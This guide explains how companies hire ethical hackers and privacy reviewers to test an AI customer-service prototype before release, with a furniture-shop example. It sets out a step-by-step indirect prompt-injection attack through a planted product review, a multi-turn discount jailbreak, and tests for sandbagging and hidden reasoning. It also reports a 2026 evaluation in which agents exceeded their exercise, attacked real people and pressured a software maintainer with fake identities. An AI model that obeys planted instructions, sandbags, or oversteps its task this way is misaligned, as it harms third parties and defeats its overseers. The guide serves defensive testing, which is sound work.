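# Hiring Ethical Hackers and External Privacy Reviewers to Test an AI Prototype Before Public Release

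## What an AI prototype contains and who is hired to test it

Before releasing an AI service, while few people can use it, a company can test a prototype to find out how someone could misuse it, break into it or extract personal data from it. The company can do this work itself or pay outsiders, including ethical hackers and privacy reviewers. Ethical hackers are security specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission to find and report flaws. Privacy reviewers examine what personal data the service collects, where it goes, who can access it and what can leak.

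An AI service includes the model, which is the trained program that produces the text, and the software, data stores, tools and accounts through which people use the model. Many flaws are in those surrounding parts.

### The running example

Suppose an online furniture shop has built a customer-service assistant. A customer asks on the shop's website whether they can return a scratched table. The assistant looks up the returns policy and the order, finds a note that the customer complained in March, writes a reply and emails a return label. The shop rents its model from a large AI company, has trained it further on two years of support chats, and has built most of the rest itself.

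| Part | What it is in the shop's assistant | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The rented language model, with the shop's extra training | It gives false or harmful answers |
| System instructions | Text from the shop that precedes every conversation: discuss orders, offer no discounts | A customer talks the model into ignoring or revealing them |
| Retrieval store | A searchable index of policies, product reviews, orders and customers' letters | One customer's question brings up another customer's letter |
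| Memory | Notes on each customer that last between conversations | A false note planted today distorts answers next month |
| Tools | Functions the model can call: find an order, issue a label, send an email | An email with order details goes to a stranger |
| Interfaces | The chat window and the programming interface (API) behind it | An attacker skips the window and sends requests to the API |
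| Logs | Records of conversations and tool calls | Staff or intruders read addresses and complaints |
| Training data | The text that shaped the model, including the old support chats | The model repeats a phone number from a past chat |
| Suppliers | The model's developer, the cloud host, the email company | A supplier changes the model or keeps copies of messages |

To build the retrieval store, software cuts each document into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the software finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's and pastes them into the prompt, the text that the model receives. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The prompt then contains the shop's rules, the customer's question and the retrieved passages as one continuous text.

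The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* ranks prompt injection first for 2026, then disclosure of sensitive information, then "excessive agency", which roughly means giving the system more power to act than its job needs. The other seven are supply chain risks, poisoned data or models, unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in embeddings, and improper handling of output. Few of the ten concern the model alone. For example, excessive agency depends largely on which tools the shop connects, and the embedding weaknesses are in the shop's index.

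### Three jobs and the flaws they find

Red teaming is the structured probing of an AI model or service for harmful, insecure or unintended behaviour. A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attack on a defined system, and it ends in a report of exploitable flaws. A privacy review traces how personal data moves through the service.

The distinction between red teaming and penetration testing is loose. In cybersecurity, red teaming means imitating a realistic adversary against a whole system. *What is Red Teaming?*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, keeps some of that breadth by including "infrastructural threats" among the things to look for. OWASP's *AI security testing* takes a narrower view, separating attacks on the AI from conventional penetration testing, and recommends combining the two for systems that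 act through tools. A company buying a "red team" should therefore ask which parts of the service the team will test.

Suppose a customer gets a shop's AI assistant to confirm in writing, over ten messages, that she can buy a sofa for 40 euros. She claims that a colleague promised her a discount, then proposes a game in which the assistant must agree with her. A red teamer finds this kind of flaw by talking to the assistant at length. OWASP uses a similar case, a car dealership's chatbot that quotes prices, and warns that limits which hold on the first turn of a conversation may fail by the tenth. A penetration tester would probably miss this flaw, since the customer used her own account and the chat window as the shop intended. A privacy reviewer would miss it too, because no personal data was exposed. It still counts as a flaw under the broad definition that *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and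 colleagues, 2026) adopts for reports about AI systems: conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy, with or without malicious intent.

Breaking into the service reveals a different kind of problem. The shop's system instructions tell the model to email customers only at their registered address, but the program that sends the mail never checks the address. A penetration tester signs in as an ordinary customer, studies the requests between browser and server, and writes a request directly to the mail function, which sends an order file to an address the tester chose. OWASP recommends this kind of test, which bypasses the model, because a control that exists only in the system instructions doesn't provide dependable protection. A red teamer confined to the chat window might get a hundred refusals and conclude that the rule works, and a privacy reviewer working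 from the design documents would find the rule written there and accept it.

A customer might attach a letter about an illness to a late return and later ask the shop to erase it. Staff delete the letter from the document folder, but its passages stay in the retrieval index and a copy stays in the logs. Only the customer's own account can retrieve the passages, so a penetration tester checking access rights finds no problem. A red teamer who has never heard of the letter has no reason to ask about it. The privacy reviewer traces the letter from upload to deletion and finds the copies.

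These divisions depend on the brief. OWASP's list of tests for retrieval systems includes checking that a deleted document leaves the index and any cache, so a penetration tester whose brief includes that test would catch the letter. OWASP also says that many retrieval failures come from configuration and "won't be caught by prompt-only red teaming". It counts a test as failed if the search software passes the model text that the customer has no right to see, even if the model doesn't use it.

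### Prompt injection

Prompt injection, the first flaw on OWASP's list, is relevant to all three jobs. It is text that a model treats as an instruction even though it comes from someone with no right to instruct the model. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types the text into the chat, for example an order to ignore the shop's rules on discounts. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the text in something the service will read later. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who never uses the recruiter's software but hides a sentence in a CV telling it to approve the CV for interview.

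In the furniture shop an indirect attack could run as follows.

1. An attacker posts a review of a table. A hidden sentence in it orders the assistant to email the customer's order history to an outside address.
2. The shop's software adds the review to the retrieval store with all the others.
3. Another customer asks whether the table scratches easily, and the search brings up the review.
4. The software joins the shop's instructions, the question and the review into one prompt.
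5. The model treats the hidden sentence as an order and calls the email tool.

A red teamer can test whether the model obeys the sentence, and a penetration tester can test whether the mail program sends the message. The privacy reviewer asks why answering a question about scratches required the order history at all.

In OWASP's procedure for such a test, testers put the hostile text into a document, let the ordinary pipeline take it in, confirm that a search returns it, and only then check whether the model acts on it. This order lets them tell index failures from model failures. Testers should also run each attack many times, since the same prompt can produce different outputs, and report how often it succeeds instead of a single pass or fail.

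A complete fix for prompt injection looks unlikely. David C compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which separate the command from the user's text so that the database never runs that text. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text before it, including both the shop's rules and the stranger's review. Developers can train a model to favour its proper instructions, mark outside content as data or filter suspicious phrases, but David C expects these measures only to reduce the risk.

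David C advises limiting the damage with ordinary software that restricts what the system can do, whatever the model outputs. The article cites a rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an assistant that has just read a stranger's review could not send order histories by email.

It is less clear how much harm prompt injection does in practice. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners ranked it as the top risk for the third year running, although relatively few incidents were recorded. The ranking reflects how dangerous people who build and defend these systems think prompt injection is, and it is weak evidence of how often attackers succeed.

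### Where the two practices came from

Penetration testing grew out of military worries about shared computers. Ware (1970), in *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, published the conclusions of a US defence task force, formed in October 1967, on protecting classified information in machines that many people used at once. By 1972 the research organisation RAND had tested system security through penetration, as Turn, Fredrickson and Hollingworth (1972) recount in *Data Security Research at The RAND Corporation*. Two Air Force officers, Karger and Schell (1974), then attacked Multics, an operating system that the Air Force was considering for secret and top-secret work. In *Multics Security Evaluation*, they judged it better designed than its contemporaries but not secure. They also cautioned that a "tiger team" of expert attackers can show that vulnerabilities exist but cannot prove that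 there are none, which still applies. Privacy impact assessment has civilian origins, which Clarke (2009), in *Privacy impact assessment*, traces to technology assessment and to the environmental impact statements that the United States began to require in 1970. The earliest use of the term that Clarke found was in about 1973, in connection with an ordinance in Berkeley, California, and the practice spread from the mid-1990s. The Department of Justice's *E-Government Act of 2002* describes the US law that made such assessments compulsory for federal agencies that develop or buy systems handling identifiable information. Clarke insists that a proper assessment happens before or during development, considers the interests of the people affected, and goes beyond checking compliance with a statute.

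### First, second and third parties

Longpre and colleagues classify evaluations by how close the evaluator is to the developer. The developer's own staff do first-party testing, outsiders under contract do second-party testing, and outsiders independent of the developer do third-party testing. For the furniture shop, the first party would be its own engineers, the second a security firm it pays, and the third a university researcher who examines the assistant unasked. Hired ethical hackers and privacy reviewers are therefore second parties.

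The meaning of "third party" varies, which matters when a company advertises a "third-party" test. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, follow the conventions of auditing, where a second party is typically a customer or other contractual partner checking that a contract's terms are met. They note that some people would call a paid consultant a third party, while others would say the consultant's work isn't external oversight at all, because the company being examined pays for it.

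The shop's supplier will usually have tested the model already. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) observe in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that companies building on someone else's model may simply trust that it is safe enough. But the supplier's tests cannot have covered the shop's index, memory or mail program. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft staff who had already probed GPT-4 found new risks when they tested the finished version of Bing Chat, the search assistant built on it.

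### Where people disagree

The first disagreement is about who should test. Kennedy and colleagues report the criticism that in-house teams know too much about the product, lack diversity and look for harms the developer has already listed. Longpre and colleagues add that independent outsiders bring more people, wider expertise and freedom from conflicts of interest. A company that hires contractors gains some outside expertise, but it still chooses and pays the testers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns of conflicts of interest and very short deadlines in commissioned evaluations of the leading AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges, but the same paper maintains that independent evaluation still depends on the companies' goodwill.

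People also disagree about how much access testers should get. A black-box tester sees roughly what a customer sees, while a white-box tester also receives design documents, code or other internal information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that most outside evaluators of leading AI systems get only black-box access through an API, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that this is too little for many rigorous audits. The shop can give a tester access to its own code, index and logs, but not to the internals of a model it rents.

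Privacy specialists disagree about how to review a prototype. Some examine data flows, contracts and legal grounds on paper, as EU law requires before high-risk processing of personal data. They cannot tell from a data-flow diagram whether the model will repeat a customer's phone number. Others try to extract the old support chats from the trained model, but even if they fail, the shop may have had no right to train on those chats.

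The remaining dispute is whether findings can stop a release. If nobody can entirely remove the prompt injection flaw, a rule that blocks launch while any finding is open could keep the assistant off the website for good. OWASP instead fails a test when the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is, and adds that testers should not dismiss severe outcomes merely because they seldom see them. David C goes further and says a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Both standards require somebody to decide how much risk is acceptable, and in most companies that person also wants the product to launch.

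## The case for outside experts who probe the model

A developer can test only for the harms its staff think of. Engineers may not recognise a dangerous step in a laboratory protocol, or a political insult in a language none of them speaks. Supporters of outside probing therefore say people with other languages, professions and attack skills should try a model before the public does. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, published in July 2026, argues that finding many of the most dangerous failures takes specialist or regional knowledge that "no single internal team can fully replicate on its own".

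OpenAI has used outside testers since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for doing so: outsiders discover new risks, get past safeguards that the developer thought adequate, supply professional knowledge, and make the results easier to trust. Ahmad and colleagues find outsiders especially useful when a model gains a new ability, such as speech, for which nobody yet has a reliable benchmark (a standard test with a fixed way of scoring).

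### The steps of a campaign

Ahmad and colleagues call an effort to test one model, system or area of concern a "campaign". It starts with a threat model, a written account of what is worth protecting, who might attack it, and how. Each area of testing should ideally have a starting hypothesis that answers "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For the furniture shop, one hypothesis might be that a customer will talk the assistant into a discount that the shop then has to honour. The developer's staff generally set the first priorities, because they have seen the early test results and know which abilities to expect. Outside testers then add to the list. One who has investigated retail fraud might suggest refund scams that the shop's engineers have never heard of.

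The threat model also determines whom to recruit. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and signs that the model could act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading and biased images. Recruits can be individuals, academic groups or specialist firms. The largest campaign that OpenAI has described in detail was for GPT-4o, a model that can listen and answer in speech. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outsiders from 29 countries took part, speaking 45 languages between them and working in fields that included chemistry, child safety, finance and linguistics. *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* (Siva Kumar, 2025) reports that the members of Microsoft's internal team speak 17 languages. The number of languages is little guide to how thoroughly anyone tested in each of them, and some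 of the 45 may have had only one or two speakers.

Testers have to think like attackers and read disturbing material, so Ahmad and colleagues recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental-health support. They also point out that testers with their own research or businesses gain an advantage from seeing a model early.

The developer next decides which version of the model the testers will see. This summary of the options in the white paper shows that each has a drawback.

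| Version | What testers can learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased, no safeguards | What the model can do, and how serious the risks are without protection | It is harder to use, and later changes may make the findings obsolete |
| Unreleased, some safeguards | Whether the refusals trained into the model hold | It is not as safe as the product will be |
| Unreleased, safeguards in the model and the surrounding software | Whether filters and similar protections hold | Monitoring and enforcement against abusive users may be missing |
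| Released product | How the complete service stands up to attack | The public already has access |

In the GPT-4o campaign, testers tried several versions of the model between early March and late June 2024. Ten people began with early checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model still in development, and held single-exchange conversations. Thirty then worked with a version that had its first safeguards and could also take in images. In the third phase, 65 people tested improved safeguards over longer conversations, and in the fourth, 65 people used near-final versions in real time through the iPhone app. API testing was still under way when OpenAI published the card in August.

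The furniture shop has fewer options. Because it rents a finished model, it probably cannot give testers a version without the supplier's safeguards. It can switch off its own safeguards, such as a filter that blocks any reply containing an unapproved price, and count how often the model's replies include one. Then it can switch the filter back on and have the testers try to get round it.

The interface affects what testers find. With an API, they can send thousands of prompts from a script. In the consumer product, they see what users will see, and on a purpose-built testing page they can compare several answers to the same prompt side by side. To find unknown risks, the developer describes the product and lets testers explore freely, whereas to check a known risk, it gives them a threat model and a fixed format for presenting results.

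Testers usually record each discovery in a set format that includes the prompt and response or the whole conversation, the category of harm, a risk level, and the reasons for that level. A report on the shop's assistant might contain the ten messages in which a customer got a sofa for 40 euros, the category "unauthorised discount", the rating "high", and a note that the shop may have to honour a written promise. The developer's staff then check whether an existing policy covers the case and whether the response broke it. If no policy applies, they must decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. Outside testers and the developer sometimes disagree about what is acceptable.

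In the last step, the developer turns individual reports into repeatable tests. OpenAI did this for DALL-E 3, where a language model writes the request that the image generator receives. Testers had found ways to obtain misleading images, sexual content and images of self-harm, and OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts like theirs. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, then checked whether the language model had refused each forbidden prompt or rewritten it enough before the image generator ran. OpenAI could run the same check on later versions without hiring the testers again.

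Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that these campaigns take a lot of time and money, and that smaller organisations may not be able to run them at scale. The furniture shop might hire two people for a week, say a fraud investigator and someone who speaks its customers' second language, and save every successful conversation as a test.

### What testers found and what developers changed

The best-documented discovery from the GPT-4o campaign is that the model, on rare occasions, imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI had already considered deliberate impersonation, because an earlier speech generator, Voice Engine, carried similar risks. Ahmad and colleagues credit red teaming with uncovering the unintentional imitation.

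OpenAI trained the model on examples in which the correct answer always used one of a few preset voices, created with actors. It also added a classifier that checks the speech as the model produces it and ends the conversation if the voice departs from the preset. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure, and 96% of its alarms were correct in English and 95% in other languages. It may still end conversations in other languages unnecessarily. Neither change removed the cause. OpenAI writes that unintentional voice generation "still exists as a weakness of the model", so users are protected from the imitation only while the classifier works.

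The same card reports improvements in other areas the testers had probed. An early version refused to identify a speaker by voice in 83% of the cases where it should have, and the released version did so in 98%. On questions about a speaker's personal traits, such as accent or intelligence, correct behaviour rose from 60% to 84%. These comparisons reflect every change OpenAI made between the two versions, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the outsiders' reports.

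Other campaigns also led to repairs. Testers of OpenAI's image generators got past the block on sexual content with "visual synonyms", which are innocent descriptions of things that look like a forbidden image. OpenAI strengthened the block before release. *OpenAI*, a case study by the security firm ControlPlane, describes the work of the firm's employee Torin van den Bulk, who tested GPT-4o and three later products. One of them was Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf. Testers attacked it with spoofed emails and malicious web pages, and OpenAI built a monitor for prompt injection in response. After further rounds, the monitor's detection rate on a set of 77 attacks rose from 79% to 99%. For Deep Research, a product that browses the web and writes reports, the success rate of attacks fell from as much as 10% to zero in the tested scenarios. According to ControlPlane,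 some of those repairs came after launch.

ControlPlane sells security testing and takes its figures from OpenAI's system cards, so the case study is not independent confirmation. The results do show that developers act on what outsiders report, but they are weaker evidence about future attacks, because a monitor that recognises 76 known attacks may still miss a new kind.

### OpenAI's current programme

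OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three ways the company uses outsiders besides red teaming: independent evaluation, review of methods, and probing by subject-matter experts.

In an independent evaluation, an outside organisation uses its own methods to assess a particular ability or risk. Evaluations of GPT-5 included tests of offensive hacking, planning laboratory work and deceiving overseers. OpenAI gave evaluators early checkpoints and, when it judged this necessary, versions with fewer safeguards. Some evaluators could also read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering. This let them look for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

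OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes recent tests by outside experts. The security company Irregular gave the model 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Some of the flaws were previously unknown, including one that let a stranger read and alter data in a widely used cloud database. This kind of test measures what an attacker could do with the model, so a company like the furniture shop would learn little from it about its own assistant. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, studied whether people could monitor the model's reasoning. It found that Astra can do much more reasoning without writing it down than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and has more control over what it writes. The institute did not have time to complete its tests of Astra working as an agent.

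OpenAI chose to have outside experts review its methods for testing gpt-oss, a model it planned to let anyone download. It wanted to know whether a malicious person could train the model further until it gave serious help with biological or cyber attacks. OpenAI ran that training itself, because few outside organisations have the equipment and skills. Over several weeks, the reviewers examined the procedure and results and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting others. Such reviewers can find gaps in an argument, but they depend on the developer's experiments.

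The third arrangement comes closest to the original idea of letting professionals try the model. Before launching ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave biology experts a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to answer any request, however harmful. The experts devised their own scenarios from start to finish and scored how much the model would help a novice and someone with their own training. OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards. The scores draw on practical experience that a multiple-choice test would miss, but an expert's estimate of what a novice could achieve is less reliable than a trial with novices.

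Experts also help write the threat models. While preparing for systems more capable than Astra, OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 virologists, synthetic biologists and other specialists. They discussed which steps in making a biological weapon are hardest, and which tests would show that a model could help with them.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credit for using its models, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the outcome. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and must get OpenAI's written approval before they publish. Excerpts from the contracts classify the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. An assessor who finds a serious flaw before launch therefore needs OpenAI's permission to tell the public. Several assessors have published reports after OpenAI's review, including METR on GPT-5 and Apollo Research on o1.

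### Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance

Microsoft launched its External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA, on July 27, 2026. Through it, Microsoft's AI Red Team has given money to 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a network of specialists who will join its tests when staff lack a language, a technical skill or knowledge of a region.

The Sociotechnical Safety Lab at the University of Washington, one of the 18, is headed by Emily Tseng, who studies digital safety and technology's place in people's relationships. Pistorius (2026) reports in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* that the gift was $25,000 and that Tseng previously worked on AI safety at Microsoft Research. The Alignment Research Group at New York University, which studies the longer-term risks of highly capable language models, received the same amount,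 according to NYU (2026). If all 18 laboratories received that much, the total would be $450,000.

The gifts are unrestricted, so the laboratories don't have to test any product for Microsoft, which wants to strengthen independent research and build long-term ties with universities. Some laboratories study how people can attack or abuse AI systems, and others study how AI can help defenders. The specialists in the second part of the alliance take part in red teaming themselves. Microsoft's announcement contains no findings from either group. The alliance is good evidence that a large developer considers its internal team insufficient, but it does not yet show that such a network finds flaws the team would have missed. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Microsoft's testers Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) also acknowledge that many questions about how to conduct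 red teaming remain open.

### How to score a discovery

It is easy to rate a problem low, medium or high, but the ratings are hard to compare unless the scheme specifies what graders should look at. One tester may rate the 40-euro sofa "high" because the shop could lose money, and another may rate it "low" because nobody got hurt.

In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) describe a scheme that rates the request and the response separately. They work for Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing to AI developers, businesses and public bodies. They designed the scheme for cybersecurity, where the topic of a request is a poor guide to its harm. For example, defenders and attackers both use port scanners, which are programs that find open entry points on a network.

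The grader first rates what the user asked for, before reading the response, because the harmfulness of the answer affects how malicious the request looks. The grader then rates how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. For example, working attack code brings the user closer than an explanation of the attack, because the user no longer has to write the code and only needs to find a target.

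The two ratings together determine the severity, from P0 (critical) through P1 (high) to P2 (medium). If a user asks for help checking their own code and the model supplies a working vulnerability scanner, the finding is medium. The same scanner is a critical finding if the user named a victim. Graders score a conversation as a whole, so three harmless-looking pieces count as a complete tool if they add up to one. They also disregard cover stories, such as a user's claim to be a penetration tester.

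Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure. To catch this, the testers write four versions of a request on the same topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. This test would suit the furniture shop. Its assistant would fail if it refused to tell a customer where her own parcel is, or if it harmfully answered her innocent question with a neighbour's address.

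In September 2026 Scale ran 1,849 prompts against six models and had a language model judge the answers. The judge counted an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which anyone can download, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. The leading models available only through their developers all stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%. One reason for caution about these numbers is that Scale wrote the prompts and profits when companies decide they need such tests. Another is that the numbers come from single prompts, while Oathout and colleagues themselves recommend scoring whole conversations and testing models as agents that write and run code. The case for separating the request from the response doesn't depend on these figures, and a company can adopt the scheme without hiring Scale.

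Testers can also compare models' answers instead of rating each one on an absolute scale. ControlPlane reports that testers of OpenAI's o3-mini saw its answers next to those of other models, without knowing which was which. Testers, their peers and outside raters judged the answers for safety, and a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turned their judgements into positive scores. If models A and B have scores a and b, the chance of raters preferring A is a / (a + b). With scores of 3 and 1, raters should prefer A three times in four. People often find it easier to compare two answers than to place one on a scale, but a developer cannot tell from a ranking whether the best model is safe enough to release.

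All these methods depend on graders who understand the answers. Ahmad and colleagues expect such graders to be harder to find as models improve, since fewer people will know enough to judge the risk of an answer in an advanced field.

### From anecdotes to measurements

A sceptic could say that expert probing yields only anecdotes. Testers choose prompts that they expect to succeed, so a list of 20 failures can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users will meet one. Another group of experts might have produced a different list. A developer that fixes those 20 and announces that the model is safe has learned very little about failures the testers didn't find.

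Supporters can accept most of this and reply that someone has to discover a problem before anyone can measure it. OpenAI could not have measured how often GPT-4o imitated its users until somebody noticed that it did. GPT-4's testers found that the model could encrypt and decrypt text in formats such as Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. OpenAI then built tests to see whether one model could hide text that another could recover. It also reused material from the GPT-4o campaign to check whether safeguards held across many voices and accents. Automated attackers can produce far more examples than people, but OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) acknowledges that they often repeat known strategies.

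OpenAI now routinely reuses discoveries. When someone reports a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its refusals) in the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reproduces it, works on a defence and tests again. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also checks new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, and it measured Astra partly on requests written by human red teamers.

The security company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 prompt injection attacks selected from its earlier competitions. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − (1 − p)^15, and 8.5% would correspond to a p of about 0.6%. Real attacks differ in strength, so the formula is a rough guide, but it shows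 why a shop shouldn't be reassured when an attack fails on the first few tries.

The sceptic is still right that these rates describe a collection of attacks that somebody chose, and OpenAI warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult tests do not represent ordinary use. OpenAI has also dropped two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models do so well on them that the scores no longer distinguish one model from another. A developer that relies on such tests will therefore need people to find new attacks from time to time.

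## The case for penetration testing the whole service

A service can leak customers' data even if its model refuses every hostile request. If the furniture shop's website shows an order to anyone who types its number, a stranger can read other people's addresses without talking to the assistant. Supporters of penetration testing argue that flaws in the logins, databases, tools and logs around the model can harm users, so testers should attack the whole service as software that handles untrusted input. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, describes AI agents as "just another attack surface that processes untrusted input".

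One practical argument for testing the whole service is that a company can repair its own software. The shop can add the missing address check to its own mail program, even though it cannot retrain its supplier's model to resist every hidden instruction.

Filters that look for suspicious text only reduce the risk, and *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that even a tiny failure rate is unacceptable when an agent can reach someone's email or bank. If an attack works once in a thousand tries and 50,000 people run into it, about 50 of them lose data.

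Many of the flaws are also old. Trail of Bits attacked several AI browsers that did too little to isolate websites from one another, and found it could spread false information and leak data between sites. The firm recognised patterns that web developers had spent years learning to defend against.

### The contract and the rules of engagement

Attacking a computer without permission can be a crime, so a penetration test starts with written authorisation from the owner. The rules of engagement give the details and set the limits of the test. The parties agree these rules before the test begins, and testers can then carry out the listed activities without asking again, according to *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute. The definition comes from NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2008).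 In study notes on that guide, Rolling Thunder Security calls planning the most important phase and warns that careless break-in attempts can cause outages or corrupt data.

The furniture shop's rules might look like this.

| Term | What the shop and the testers agree |
|---|---|
| Targets | A copy of the website, the chat API, the retrieval store, the memory and the mail program |
| Off limits | The live shop, and the systems of the model supplier and the email company |
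| Methods | Hostile documents, altered requests and password guessing, but no flooding of servers |
| Dates | Ten working days, ending four weeks before launch |
| Accounts | Three invented customers, one support employee and one administrator |
| Information | Source code, system instructions and design documents |
| Urgent reports | A phone call the same day if testers reach real personal data or take over an account |
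| Contacts | One person on each side who can stop the test at any hour |
| Evidence | Encrypted storage, and deletion after 12 months |
| Deliverables | A draft report, a briefing, a final report and scripts that repeat each attack |

The shop can authorise attacks only on what it owns. RootGuard's *Penetration Testing* advises extra care with cloud hosts and other third parties, whose own rules and contracts apply. If the email company says no, the testers must stop where the shop's program hands a message to it.

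Some of these terms are standard. RMA Security's *Rules of Engagement Template*, which a testing firm wrote for its own clients, promises immediate notice of critical findings, a draft report for the client to review, and deletion of the evidence after 12 months. Reviewing the draft lets the client correct factual errors, but it also lets managers ask for gentler wording. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide*, which covers a British government scheme for approved testing companies, makes a named team leader accountable for each test and reachable throughout. Companies can start from the templates for the rules and the report in GSA's *Conducting Penetration Test Exercises* (2022), a US government agency's guide.

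The test accounts should hold invented data, because a successful attack on real records would itself be a privacy breach. The shop needs at least two invented customers, so that a tester can sign in as one and try to reach the other's orders. It helps to give each a phone number that appears nowhere else, so that a simple text search will find it if it turns up in the wrong conversation, a log or an outgoing email. OWASP recommends pairing each attack with an automatic check of this kind wherever possible.

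How much to tell the testers depends on the purpose and the budget. A black-box test shows how far an uninformed stranger could get, but the testers may spend half the time working out how the service is built. A white-box test starts from the code and documents, and Softomate Solutions, an IT company, considers it more thorough for the same money. A grey-box test falls between the two, and the testers might have a working login but no code.

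*The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) examined the files that assemble prompts for Browser Use, an open-source agent that operates a web browser. The software put text from web pages at the end of the prompt, where it tends to have more influence on the model, and nothing in the base prompt marked that text as untrusted. A black-box tester could have shown that attacks worked without learning why. For a prototype with a launch date, white-box testing is usually the better choice because the shop needs to know what to repair.

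### Keeping an agent inside the test

An agent chooses its own steps, and some of them may reach people who never agreed to take part. This happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated networks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, because it wanted to see the models' full abilities.

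In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

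The institute traces the behaviour to several causes. The task was hard, and mistakes in some of the prompts made it look impossible to complete in the intended way. Nobody had told the agents not to interact with the outside world, and staff were not watching the runs live. The behaviour began on July 25. AISI's security team noticed it on July 28, when general monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour.

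A clearer instruction might not have been enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in simulation and found that the model sometimes kept attacking even after writing in its working notes that it should not. Wrong assumptions about the test environment are also dangerous. Anthropic found four other incidents, all in tests built by one outside partner, in which Claude had been told it had no internet access but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

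UK AISI paused its riskiest tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it was able to resume most of its work by October 1, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs the tests. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) similarly advises limiting the agent's permissions, issuing credentials that expire quickly, rehearsing the emergency shutdown, and not relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards.

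The furniture shop's assistant is much less dangerous because nobody has asked it to hack anything, but it can still email a real customer during a test. The shop can send all outgoing mail to a dummy mailbox, replace the refund system with a stand-in that only records requests, and block every outside connection except the one to the model supplier. OWASP also calls for testing with the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the finished product, so the shop should replace only the last step of each action. If the stand-in for the mail program skips the real program's address check, the testers will report a flaw that isn't in the finished product or miss a real one.

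### Attacking the service layer by layer

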